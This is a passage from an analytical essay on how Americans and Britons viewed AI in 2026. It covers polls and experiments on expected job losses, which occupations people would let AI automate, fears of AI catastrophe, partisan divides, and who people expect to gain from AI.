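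Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". One short text may not change them, but expectations have changed over longer periods. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Workers' fears also seem to reflect what AI can do in their own occupations. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This pattern matches estimates of which occupations AI could automate most.

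People may therefore change their expectations when they see AI doing work like their own, but not when they read a date predicted by an expert. Reading any of the three versions of the text raised concern about unemployment, so the text itself did have an effect. The date may have been too small a detail to matter, especially to people who had been hearing similar predictions since the release of ChatGPT.

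### Better and cheaper AI in 940 occupations

The strongest evidence for the rival view, that people object to AI because it does not work well enough, comes from a 2025 Harvard working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley. They asked about one occupation at a time rather than jobs in general. Each of their 2,357 American participants rated ten occupations chosen at random from 940, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

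In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), participants read a standard title and description of each occupation from O*NET, a US government database. They then said whether AI, given its current capabilities, should help workers with their core tasks (*augmentation*) or do those tasks itself (*automation*). They next imagined an AI that outperformed people at the same tasks for much less money, and rated their support again.

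Most raters supported automation in 282 of the 940 occupations (30.0%) with AI as it stood, and in 548 (58.3%) with the better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on AI's performance and will fade as it improves.

People's opinions may have changed less than the increase suggests, because an occupation counts only if more than half of its raters support automation. If support varied across occupations in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a rise in average support from about 42% to about 53% would be enough to raise the share of occupations with majority support from 30% to 58%. The figures also give every occupation equal weight, however many people work in it.

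With so few ratings per occupation, chance affects which ones have majority support. If 45% of all Americans wanted to automate an occupation, a majority of a random group of 25 would still favor it about 30% of the time. The results for single occupations are therefore unreliable, but chance can't explain why support rose across hundreds of them.

A survey of workers also found that doubts about AI's performance were about twice as common as fears of job loss. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* reports that among 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, 45% doubted AI's accuracy and reliability and 23% feared losing their jobs. In the underlying paper, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), only 28% of participants expressed any fear or concern about using AI in their daily work, so the 45% and 23% are probably shares of that smaller group, which would not change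 the ratio between them.

The same workers were positive about automating 46% of their tasks, even after the researchers asked them to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment. But a bookkeeper who wants AI to enter receipts may not want it to do the rest of her job.

### Occupations that stay off limits

Friis and Riley also wanted to know when people objected to AI in principle. Economists use the word *repugnance* for the feeling that some transactions, such as the sale of organs, are wrong even if both sides agree to them. Friis and Riley adapted the idea to AI with seven statements about each occupation. One was that machines should never do the job, even if AI became far more advanced, and another was that the respondent would feel betrayed to learn that the job involved AI.

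The average of a person's seven answers gives a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral midpoint. For each occupation, Friis and Riley averaged the scores of everyone who had rated it and calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences between raters. They obtained this range by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated random samples from the ratings and recalculating the average each time. They then put the occupation into one of three classes:

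| Class | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Morally repugnant | entirely above 4 |
| Morally ambivalent | includes 4 |
| Morally permissible | entirely below 4 |

Whether an occupation counts as ambivalent therefore depends partly on how many people rated it. Suppose an occupation's scores average 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 25 raters, the interval runs from about 3.8 to 5.0, which makes the occupation ambivalent. With 100 raters and the same average, it runs from about 4.1 to 4.7, which makes the occupation repugnant. A larger survey might have found more occupations that people objected to in principle.

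*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on an economist's blog, lists some of the highest and lowest scores:

| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
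| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

About 12% of the occupations, or roughly 113, stayed off limits to AI however well it performed. Many involve caregiving, emotional support, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Performance may be irrelevant for athletes, for example, because people go to a baseball game to watch other people play, even though a machine can already throw a ball faster than any pitcher.

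Friis and Riley also compared repugnance with what AI can do. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent zones", people would accept automation of jobs such as cashier and conveyor operator, but AI can't yet deliver it.

The occupations that people wanted to protect tended to pay more and employed disproportionately many White and female workers. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that attitudes follow economic consequences. If people had opposed automation mainly to protect the lowest-paid workers, we would expect them to be more protective of cashiers.

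Even so, consequences may explain some of the remaining opposition. In about 42% of occupations, most raters did not support automation even when AI was described as better and cheaper. Automation was classed as morally repugnant in only 12% of occupations, so at least 30%, or roughly 280, lacked majority support without reaching that threshold. Participants may have worried about the workers, doubted that AI could ever be so good, or objected in principle but less strongly.

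The repugnance scale can't rule out worries about consequences either, although its statements do separate objections to AI from doubts about its performance. Someone may want childcare to stay off limits to even the most advanced AI because she thinks children would suffer or childcare workers would lose their income.

*Beyond Killer Robots* faced a similar problem in studying military AI. It measured principled opposition with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It explains that testing for opposition that depends on outcomes would require questions that vary performance, legality, civilian harm or strategic consequences.

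*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) instead sorts people's written reasons for accepting or rejecting uses of AI into cost-benefit reasons, which concern outcomes, and rule-based reasons, which treat an action as right or wrong in itself. Written reasons can reveal objections that a list of statements would miss, but people may give a moral reason for an opinion they formed because they feared for their job.

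People also draw moral lines within a single occupation. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI and why. One academic was happy for AI to supply the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A rating of lecturers as an occupation would average the two tasks together.

The same may be true of doctors. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a March 2026 poll that asked who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Of the respondents, 81% preferred AI and a human doctor together, 14% a doctor alone, and 3% AI alone. So even if AI were more accurate, 84% would accept it in the process, but 95% would still want a doctor involved.

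### Why one scenario changed opinion and the other did not

In the Harvard study, Friis and Riley told participants to imagine that AI outperformed people, while Menon and Zhang gave theirs a forecast, which they were free to disbelieve. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do a transportation planner's work can still say what should happen if it could. Friis and Riley's results therefore suggest what people would accept if they were convinced of AI's abilities. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that a forecast is not enough to change people's minds about job losses.

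The experiments also measured different outcomes. A person can support automating file clerks' jobs and still worry about unemployment and want the government to pay for retraining. The Harvard scenario did not specify what would happen to the clerks, so participants could imagine them retiring or finding other work.

It is easier to believe that displaced workers would find other jobs when each occupation is considered separately. If AI replaced only file clerks, many of them could become cashiers or switchboard operators. If it replaced workers in all 548 occupations where most raters accepted automation, far fewer jobs would be left for them to move into. Someone could consistently approve of each change on its own and oppose all of them together. This would fit Pew's 2017 finding that most Americans wanted limits on automation even when the machines were better and cheaper.

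The imagined AI was also cheaper, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase in support came from performance alone. Cost may have mattered a great deal, as prices did in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues. Some participants may have expected cheaper AI to lower prices, while others may have seen it as a bigger threat to wages.

Four scenarios would separate the effect of better performance from that of lower cost: AI that is better, cheaper, both, or neither. If support rose as much when AI was only better as when it was both, performance would account for the whole increase.

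Another weakness is that the same people rated both scenarios, always starting with current AI. Comparing each person's two ratings avoids differences between groups. But when the second question repeats the first with better and cheaper AI, respondents may infer that the researchers expect a more favorable answer. Assigning half of the participants to each scenario would have avoided this.

Despite these problems, the change in support is too large to dismiss. People appear more willing to hand over many occupations to AI when it can do them well. Experience with AI may also increase support, since using ChatGPT improved people's opinion of AI in the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues.

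But people can accept AI in a particular occupation without liking AI overall. American concern about AI stayed almost level between 2023 and 2026, even though models improved greatly. Moral objections are also more common when surveys ask about AI in general. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". When the Harvard survey asked about occupations one by one, respondents put only 12% of them clearly off limits.

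### The fear that AI will threaten human survival

Unlike most doubts about automation, the fear that AI could threaten humanity should grow as AI performs better, because an AI that files documents badly is unlikely to be such a threat.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments, with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, to test how people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others still about its potential benefits.

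The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. People who read the headlines still worried much more about the present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common criticism that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Their results are good evidence that such talk doesn't distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it could still affect which risks regulators and funders pay attention to.

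*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to argue that concerns about AI tend to go together. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that raising one concern need not reduce another. They also can't separate capability from consequences, because a headline about an AI catastrophe implies that AI will be both powerful and harmful.

In September 2026 pollsters asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned (38% and 35%), 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

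This measures both kinds of judgement. To think that AI threatens human survival, a person has to believe that AI could become powerful enough to do so and that people would fail to prevent the harm. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them:

probability of catastrophe = probability that AI becomes powerful enough × probability of catastrophe if it does

Two people who give a pollster the same estimate of AI risk could respond very differently to the same news about capability. Suppose one thinks AI has a 90% chance of becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but only a 20% chance of causing one if it does. The other puts these chances at 30% and 60%. Both therefore put the overall risk at 18%. If a breakthrough convinced both that AI would certainly become powerful enough, the first person's estimate would rise only to 20%, while the second's would rise to 60%.

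The poll has no question that separates these beliefs. When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people's fears therefore depend on how others will use AI as well as on how powerful it becomes. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

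The 73% may include Americans who don't expect AI to destroy humanity, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% called human extinction because of AI likely. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

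Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect the danger to their own lives. If this is right, people can believe that AI may become extremely dangerous without this belief having much effect on their politics.

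Quinnipiac conducted its September poll after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may also have made people more afraid of catastrophe. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) likewise describes a poll taken after warnings from industry figures. But the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives did not change noticeably between Quinnipiac's March poll (55%) and its September poll (53%).

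Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that by October about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

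## Expected growth and expected job losses in the polls of 2026

In October 2026 the research firm CivicScience polled more than 7,300 American adults online about what they expected from AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the results, the first in a series that Axios plans to publish monthly. The net score was +10 for expectations of faster economic growth and −30.4 for expectations of more jobs.

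A net score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. A score of +10 could mean that 55% were positive and 45% negative, or that 30% were positive, 20% were negative and half had no view. Separate net scores for growth and jobs also don't show how many people were both hopeful about growth and gloomy about jobs.

If the same people answered both questions, we can still calculate the minimum share who were more positive about growth than about jobs. Scoring positive answers as 1, neutral answers as 0 and negative answers as −1 gives an average of 0.10 for growth and −0.304 for jobs, a difference of 0.404. One person's two answers can differ by at most 2, so the share must be at least 20% (0.404 / 2). It is probably higher, because many people's answers would have differed by only 1.

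The index also covers AI's effects on quality of life and society, and support for AI development and new data centers. Growth was the only one of the six measures with a positive score. The overall index was 41.8 out of 100, which Berkowitz describes as broadly negative.

Someone who expects AI to speed up growth probably thinks it works fairly well, although building data centers could also raise growth for a while. If that person also expects no new jobs, they think AI is economically powerful but doubt that workers will gain much from it. This doubt is about how the gains are shared, and better AI would not necessarily change it.

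Berkowitz interprets the gap as a difference between how people think AI will affect society and how they think it will affect individuals. But the question of whether AI will create more jobs is also about the country, not the respondent's own work.

Other pollsters found less optimism about the economy. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, more Americans expected AI to affect the economy negatively than positively. The wording may explain the difference, since "the economy" can include jobs and prices, while "economic growth" suggests only total output.

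### Thirteen areas of life

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Annenberg, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked what effect AI would have on seven areas over the next ten years. In June and July it asked about six more areas, mostly questioning the same people. Annenberg's topline report (2026) gives the results for all thirteen:

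| Area | Positive | Negative | Net | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 57% | 16% | +41 | Feb–Mar |
| Government services | 24% | 31% | −7 | Feb–Mar |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | −11 | Jun–Jul |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | −19 | Feb–Mar |
| Creative arts | 22% | 43% | −21 | Feb–Mar |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | −24 | Feb–Mar |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% | −31 | Feb–Mar |
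| Environment | 15% | 48% | −33 | Jun–Jul |
| Competition with China | 5% | 43% | −38 | Feb–Mar |
| Accuracy of online news | 12% | 51% | −39 | Jun–Jul |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | −46 | Jun–Jul |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | −50 | Jun–Jul |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | −63 | Jun–Jul |

Medical research was the only area in which more people expected benefit than harm. In the same survey, only 17% thought AI's overall effect on the United States would be positive. At least 39% of adults therefore expected AI to help medical research without expecting it to be good for the country overall. Since they expected it to help with research, these people can't have thought AI was useless.

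Jobs came near the bottom, but people were even more negative about children's safety and privacy. Privacy also ranked above job loss in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey.

Annenberg's comparison of heavy users and non-users is evidence against a simple link between job fears and opinion of AI. In the summer survey, 29% of people who used AI many times a month or almost daily expected it to be good for the country, compared with 9% of those who had not used it in the past month. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to expect harm to jobs (57% and 58%), although more non-users than heavy users expected the effect to be "very negative" (41% compared with 26%).

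Opposition to new data centers in people's areas rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed (42% and 39%). The growing opposition was apparently a reaction to something more specific than AI itself. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports concern about data centers' energy and water use, but also a sharp drop in AI's favorability since December.

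### Worry about one's own job

In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of employed people said they were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. In a 2017 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, 23% of workers said they were worried about losing their job to new technology. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because Annenberg also asked about reduced hours.

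Worry about their own jobs does not explain why young adults were so negative about AI. Among people who were working, about a third of those under 30 were worried about their job or hours, compared with nearly half of those aged 30 to 49. But 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 47% of the older group. Many young adults must have had concerns beyond their present job, perhaps about the jobs they hoped to get later.

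Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes another poll in which 56% of people with household incomes under $50,000 worried about job displacement, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. It also reports a strong link between people's economic expectations and their overall view of AI. This supports the claim that attitudes toward AI depend on the consequences people expect, unless people's dislike of AI shaped their economic expectations.

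### Agreement about unemployment

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that 78% of 2,840 registered voters agreed in April that AI would increase unemployment, including majorities of both parties and of every education level. Respondents could only agree or disagree, so those who expected little change had to choose one of the two. Pew offered more options in June. McClain and Park report that 71% expected fewer jobs, 10% expected little difference, 5% expected more jobs and 14% were unsure.

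Voters were much more divided about AI as a whole. In the Verasight survey, 48% said its benefits outweighed its harms and 52% said the reverse. At least 26% of voters (78 + 48 − 100) therefore expected AI to raise unemployment but still thought it would do more good than harm. Expected job losses may have lowered these people's opinion of AI, but other considerations outweighed them. Convenience may be one of these, since 51% agreed that AI would improve their own daily life.

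Changes in opinion over time fit the claim about consequences better. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. AI improved throughout this period, so improvement alone can't explain both the fall and the rise. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was also higher in 2026 than in past years. According to Semafor, nearly eight in ten expected this, and only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Because expectations about jobs and trust in business worsened together, the survey can't show which mattered more.

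Like Americans, people in other countries worry about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about AI's effects on employment and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

### Pace and regulation

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI development was "too fast", 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026).

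If people disliked AI mainly because it didn't work well enough, more of them might want faster progress, though some might say it is moving "too fast" for the same reason. For example, a nurse whose hospital has just installed an unreliable AI system may think companies are releasing products before they are ready.

About half of adults considered it very important for the government to promote innovation, compared with about eight in ten who said this about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was job losses, including his own. His fear assumes that self-driving trucks will work well, since he could imagine them running day and night on the interstate.

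In Annenberg's spring survey, 65% of Americans also said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. The share saying "too little" was 83% among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative and 43% among those who expected it to be very positive.

### Expected and measured job losses

These fears spread while unemployment was low. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that the US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, but that hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

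That is about 5,000 layoffs a month, and the total is roughly 0.13% of the country's 160 million or so jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers had 319,000 more jobs than past trends would predict. The layoff count is a rough measure of AI's effect because some companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, while others may stop hiring, which the count would miss.

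Young workers may already have been affected. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment there had not discernibly fallen. Companies that need fewer junior staff can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone, so hiring may fall before total employment does.

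The timing suggests that public opinion is responding to job losses people expect rather than ones that have already happened. Most of the increase in Americans' concern since 2021 had occurred by August 2023, only three months after the start of the period that Goldman counted. The pollsters also asked about the next ten or twenty years, so low unemployment in 2026 doesn't show that respondents were wrong.

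But the results by age suggest that actual events matter too. Between 2024 and 2026, expectations of job losses rose most among adults under 30, the group in which researchers have found the clearest effects. Berkowitz also cites an August 2026 survey of young adults in which more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

A quarter sounds high for such a small number of layoffs, but people hear about rare events through the people they know. The 208,000 layoffs equal about 0.08% of American adults. If they were spread evenly, someone who knew 400 adults would have about a 27% chance of knowing at least one person affected:

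1 − (1 − 0.0008)^400 ≈ 0.27

Some respondents may also have blamed AI for job losses with other causes. Whether or not AI caused them, a small number of layoffs could lead far more people to expect further layoffs, because people form expectations partly from what has happened to others. This makes the two explanations hard to separate.

### An experiment with real petitions

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages about AI and automation could turn such worries into action. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and registered their plan in advance, which limits the freedom to pick favorable results.

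A computer randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by an invented politician or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined both sets of predictions and promises. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly to continue.

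In the control group, which received no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% thought politicians should intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition.

The table shows how each statement changed participants' answers compared with the control group, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
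|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

Predictions of job losses therefore increased demand for government intervention. This supports the claim that policy views follow expected consequences, but some participants may have responded to the policies the politician also promised. The study did not measure whether people came to like AI less.

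The statements had weaker effects on which policies people chose. All three slightly increased support for redistribution, including the optimistic one, so the predictions about jobs can't explain that increase. Support for taxing robots, however, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

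None of the statements clearly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Battiston and colleagues conclude that participants were more concerned about society than about themselves. They contrast this with an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This suggests that seeing what AI can do affects policy views, at least when it can do the viewer's job.

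At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to sign one of three real petitions on Change.org. About 43% of all participants had said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues argue that bringing AI into politics reduces mobilization. Their evidence comes from what people said they would do, because the researchers couldn't match real signatures to the statements people had read. Few people signed, partly because they had to leave the survey and go to another website. Still, the 3% signing rate is a reason not to assume that people who express concern in a poll will act on it.

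### Political parties and AI

Democrats have become more concerned about AI since 2021, while Republican concern has fallen since 2023. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which left the parties about level. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned, according to figures Roser takes from Pew's September report on party differences.

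Democrats were also more pessimistic than Republicans about jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to harm employment. In its spring survey, half of employed Democrats were worried about their own job or hours, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

Democrats may now be more concerned about AI than Republicans because their jobs are more exposed to it. Bove (2026), in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem*, reports that the US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, but county figures don't show that the exposed workers themselves were Democrats. Exposure also can't easily explain why Republicans were more concerned in 2023, since the occupations of each party's voters are unlikely to have changed that much in three years.

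Party loyalty may explain more of the change. President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI development. In the October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In YouGov's poll a few months earlier, the gap was only 5 points (71% and 66%). The pollsters used different methods, so the gap may have grown less than these figures suggest. If partisanship is driving the change, some people are following their party's position rather than reassessing AI's abilities or effects.

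AI was still less divisive than most political issues. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a larger share than on any other issue.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) let people choose neither party, and 51% said they agreed with neither on AI policy.

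AI was also a low priority for most voters. Boudreau found that 16% of Americans named it as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but far behind the cost of living and jobs. That figure probably understates AI's political importance, because a voter who fears losing her job to AI may name jobs instead.

Politicians have reason to be cautious about campaigning on the issue. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others in which voters were less attracted to candidates who promised to protect workers from automation than to those who promised to protect them from offshoring. Even so, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report that Democrats are taking up anxiety about AI as a theme for the next presidential election. Primary voters may be especially receptive. In Verasight's survey, 71% of people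 who had voted in a 2024 primary wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 57% of all respondents.

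## Who gains and who controls AI: opinion in 2026

People often confuse the complaint that AI's gains will go to a few people with the complaint that a few companies will make the decisions about it. Higher wages or a tax could resolve the complaint about gains. Money alone would not resolve the complaint about control, which concerns decisions such as which models a company releases and how much it tests them first.

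Suppose an AI company paid every household an equal share of its profits but refused to let outsiders check its models for safety. Someone who objected only to unequal gains would be satisfied, while someone who objected to the company's power would not. If instead a government agency approved every model but all the profits went to a few shareholders, only the second person would be satisfied.

### Who people expect to benefit

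The most detailed evidence on who gains from AI comes from Britain. In April 2026, the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior business decision-makers for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The table shows who they thought would mainly receive AI's economic benefits and what they expected to happen to jobs. Workers in the table are the 1,215 members of the public who had jobs.

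| | Public | Workers | Ages 16–29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy investors and large companies will benefit | 65% | 64% | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| Workers who become more productive will benefit | 6% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Society will share the benefits fairly | 7% | 8% | 11% | 18% | 18% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 54% | 56% | 55% | 37% |
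| AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates | 17% | 21% | 22% | 33% | 49% |

Employers were almost three times as likely as the public to expect no net loss of jobs. The employers' figure was 48%, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies* (2026). The question had no option for people who expected a moderate loss, which may be one reason 26% of the public said they didn't know.

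Even so, most employers agreed with the public that investors and large companies would take most of the gains. Doubts about whether AI works can't explain their view, since 86% of the businesses using AI reported that it had improved productivity. But the two groups agreed less than the overall figures suggest, because far more of the public were unsure. Among people who gave an answer, 83% of the public (65 / 78) and 62% of employers (58 / 93) named investors and large companies.

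Of the 396 businesses that reported higher productivity, 41% said they had used the gains to invest in more technology, 15% to cut prices and 14% to raise pay or bonuses. Yet 58% of all employers said that workers who become more productive should receive higher pay. The public's low expectations are therefore close to what employers reported, although the investment may benefit workers or customers later.

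More than half of the public (53%) wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a tax for retraining, even if this slowed the adoption of AI. Only 21% thought companies should be free to adopt AI without extra taxes, even if some workers lost out. Employers were split, 49% to 43%. But 66% of employers, the same share as the public, favored closely regulating AI companies even if it slowed development. Self-interest may explain why employers were more divided on the tax, because most would have to pay it if they replaced staff with AI, while the regulation would apply to AI companies.

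Elena Simperl, who directs an AI institute at King's, told Compare the Cloud that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI", but the survey offers little support for this. People can accept a slowdown for the sake of regulation without wanting one, but 48% of the public also said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI.

An American poll found a similar gap, with 68% of business leaders but only 27% of workers expecting to be better off in five years (Fortune, 2026). Business leaders probably had better prospects than workers anyway, so AI may account for only part of the gap.

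King's also compared its British results with an American survey that Ipsos carried out in January 2026. Similar shares of Britons (51%) and Americans (55%) expected AI to increase inequality and polarize society. But 52% of Britons expected AI to make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable, compared with only 36% of Americans. The comparison is rough because Britons were more likely to say they didn't know.

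### Choosing between workers and technology companies

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. Respondents had to choose between two federal policies, "help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI" and "incentives for American tech companies to keep innovating" so that the country would stay ahead of its rivals. Nearly 60% chose help for workers, including 67% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 50% of Trump voters.

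The full question attached a drawback to each choice, as quoted in ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation. The option of helping workers included the words "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", and the option of supporting innovation included "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs".

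This wording probably favored the workers. Under one option, technology companies would pay to help them, and under the other, ordinary people would lose their jobs for the sake of innovation. Neither option mentioned taxpayers, who might have to fund the help, or customers, who might get cheaper products. Someone who wanted both retraining and a strong AI industry had to choose between them. The appeal to national competition may have pushed some people toward innovation, but it seems weaker than a direct reference to eliminating jobs.

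Blue Rose could have measured the effect of the wording by giving a random half of respondents a version in which everyone's taxes paid for the help. If 60% had still chosen the workers, the result would have been much stronger evidence of what Americans want.

Another question had a similar flaw: it combined two proposals. A majority (55%) agreed that technology companies should not make "unlimited profits" from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. A person could support compensation for laid-off workers without wanting a limit on profits.

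People who sided with workers did not necessarily dislike AI. According to Blue Rose Research (2026), 44% of 6,594 people surveyed in March were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. But distrust of the message that AI will create "economic productivity that benefits everyone" exceeded trust by 20 percentage points. Respondents could distrust this message because they doubted either that AI would raise productivity or that everyone would benefit.

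Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which AI and robots did almost all paid work. The scenario assumed very capable machines, so doubts about performance should have had little influence on the answers. Ramamurti concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that people wanted the gains shared broadly and equally. The survey included a question about who should own the machines. Ownership involves both complaints, because an owner receives the profits and decides what the machines do.

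### Inequality and power as separate worries

Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes a survey that measured the two worries separately. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans, whom it had recruited through an online platform, how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. They answered on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The problems ranked as follows by average concern:

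| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | 9 | Plagiarism of human work |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 12 | People using AI secretly |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality AI content |
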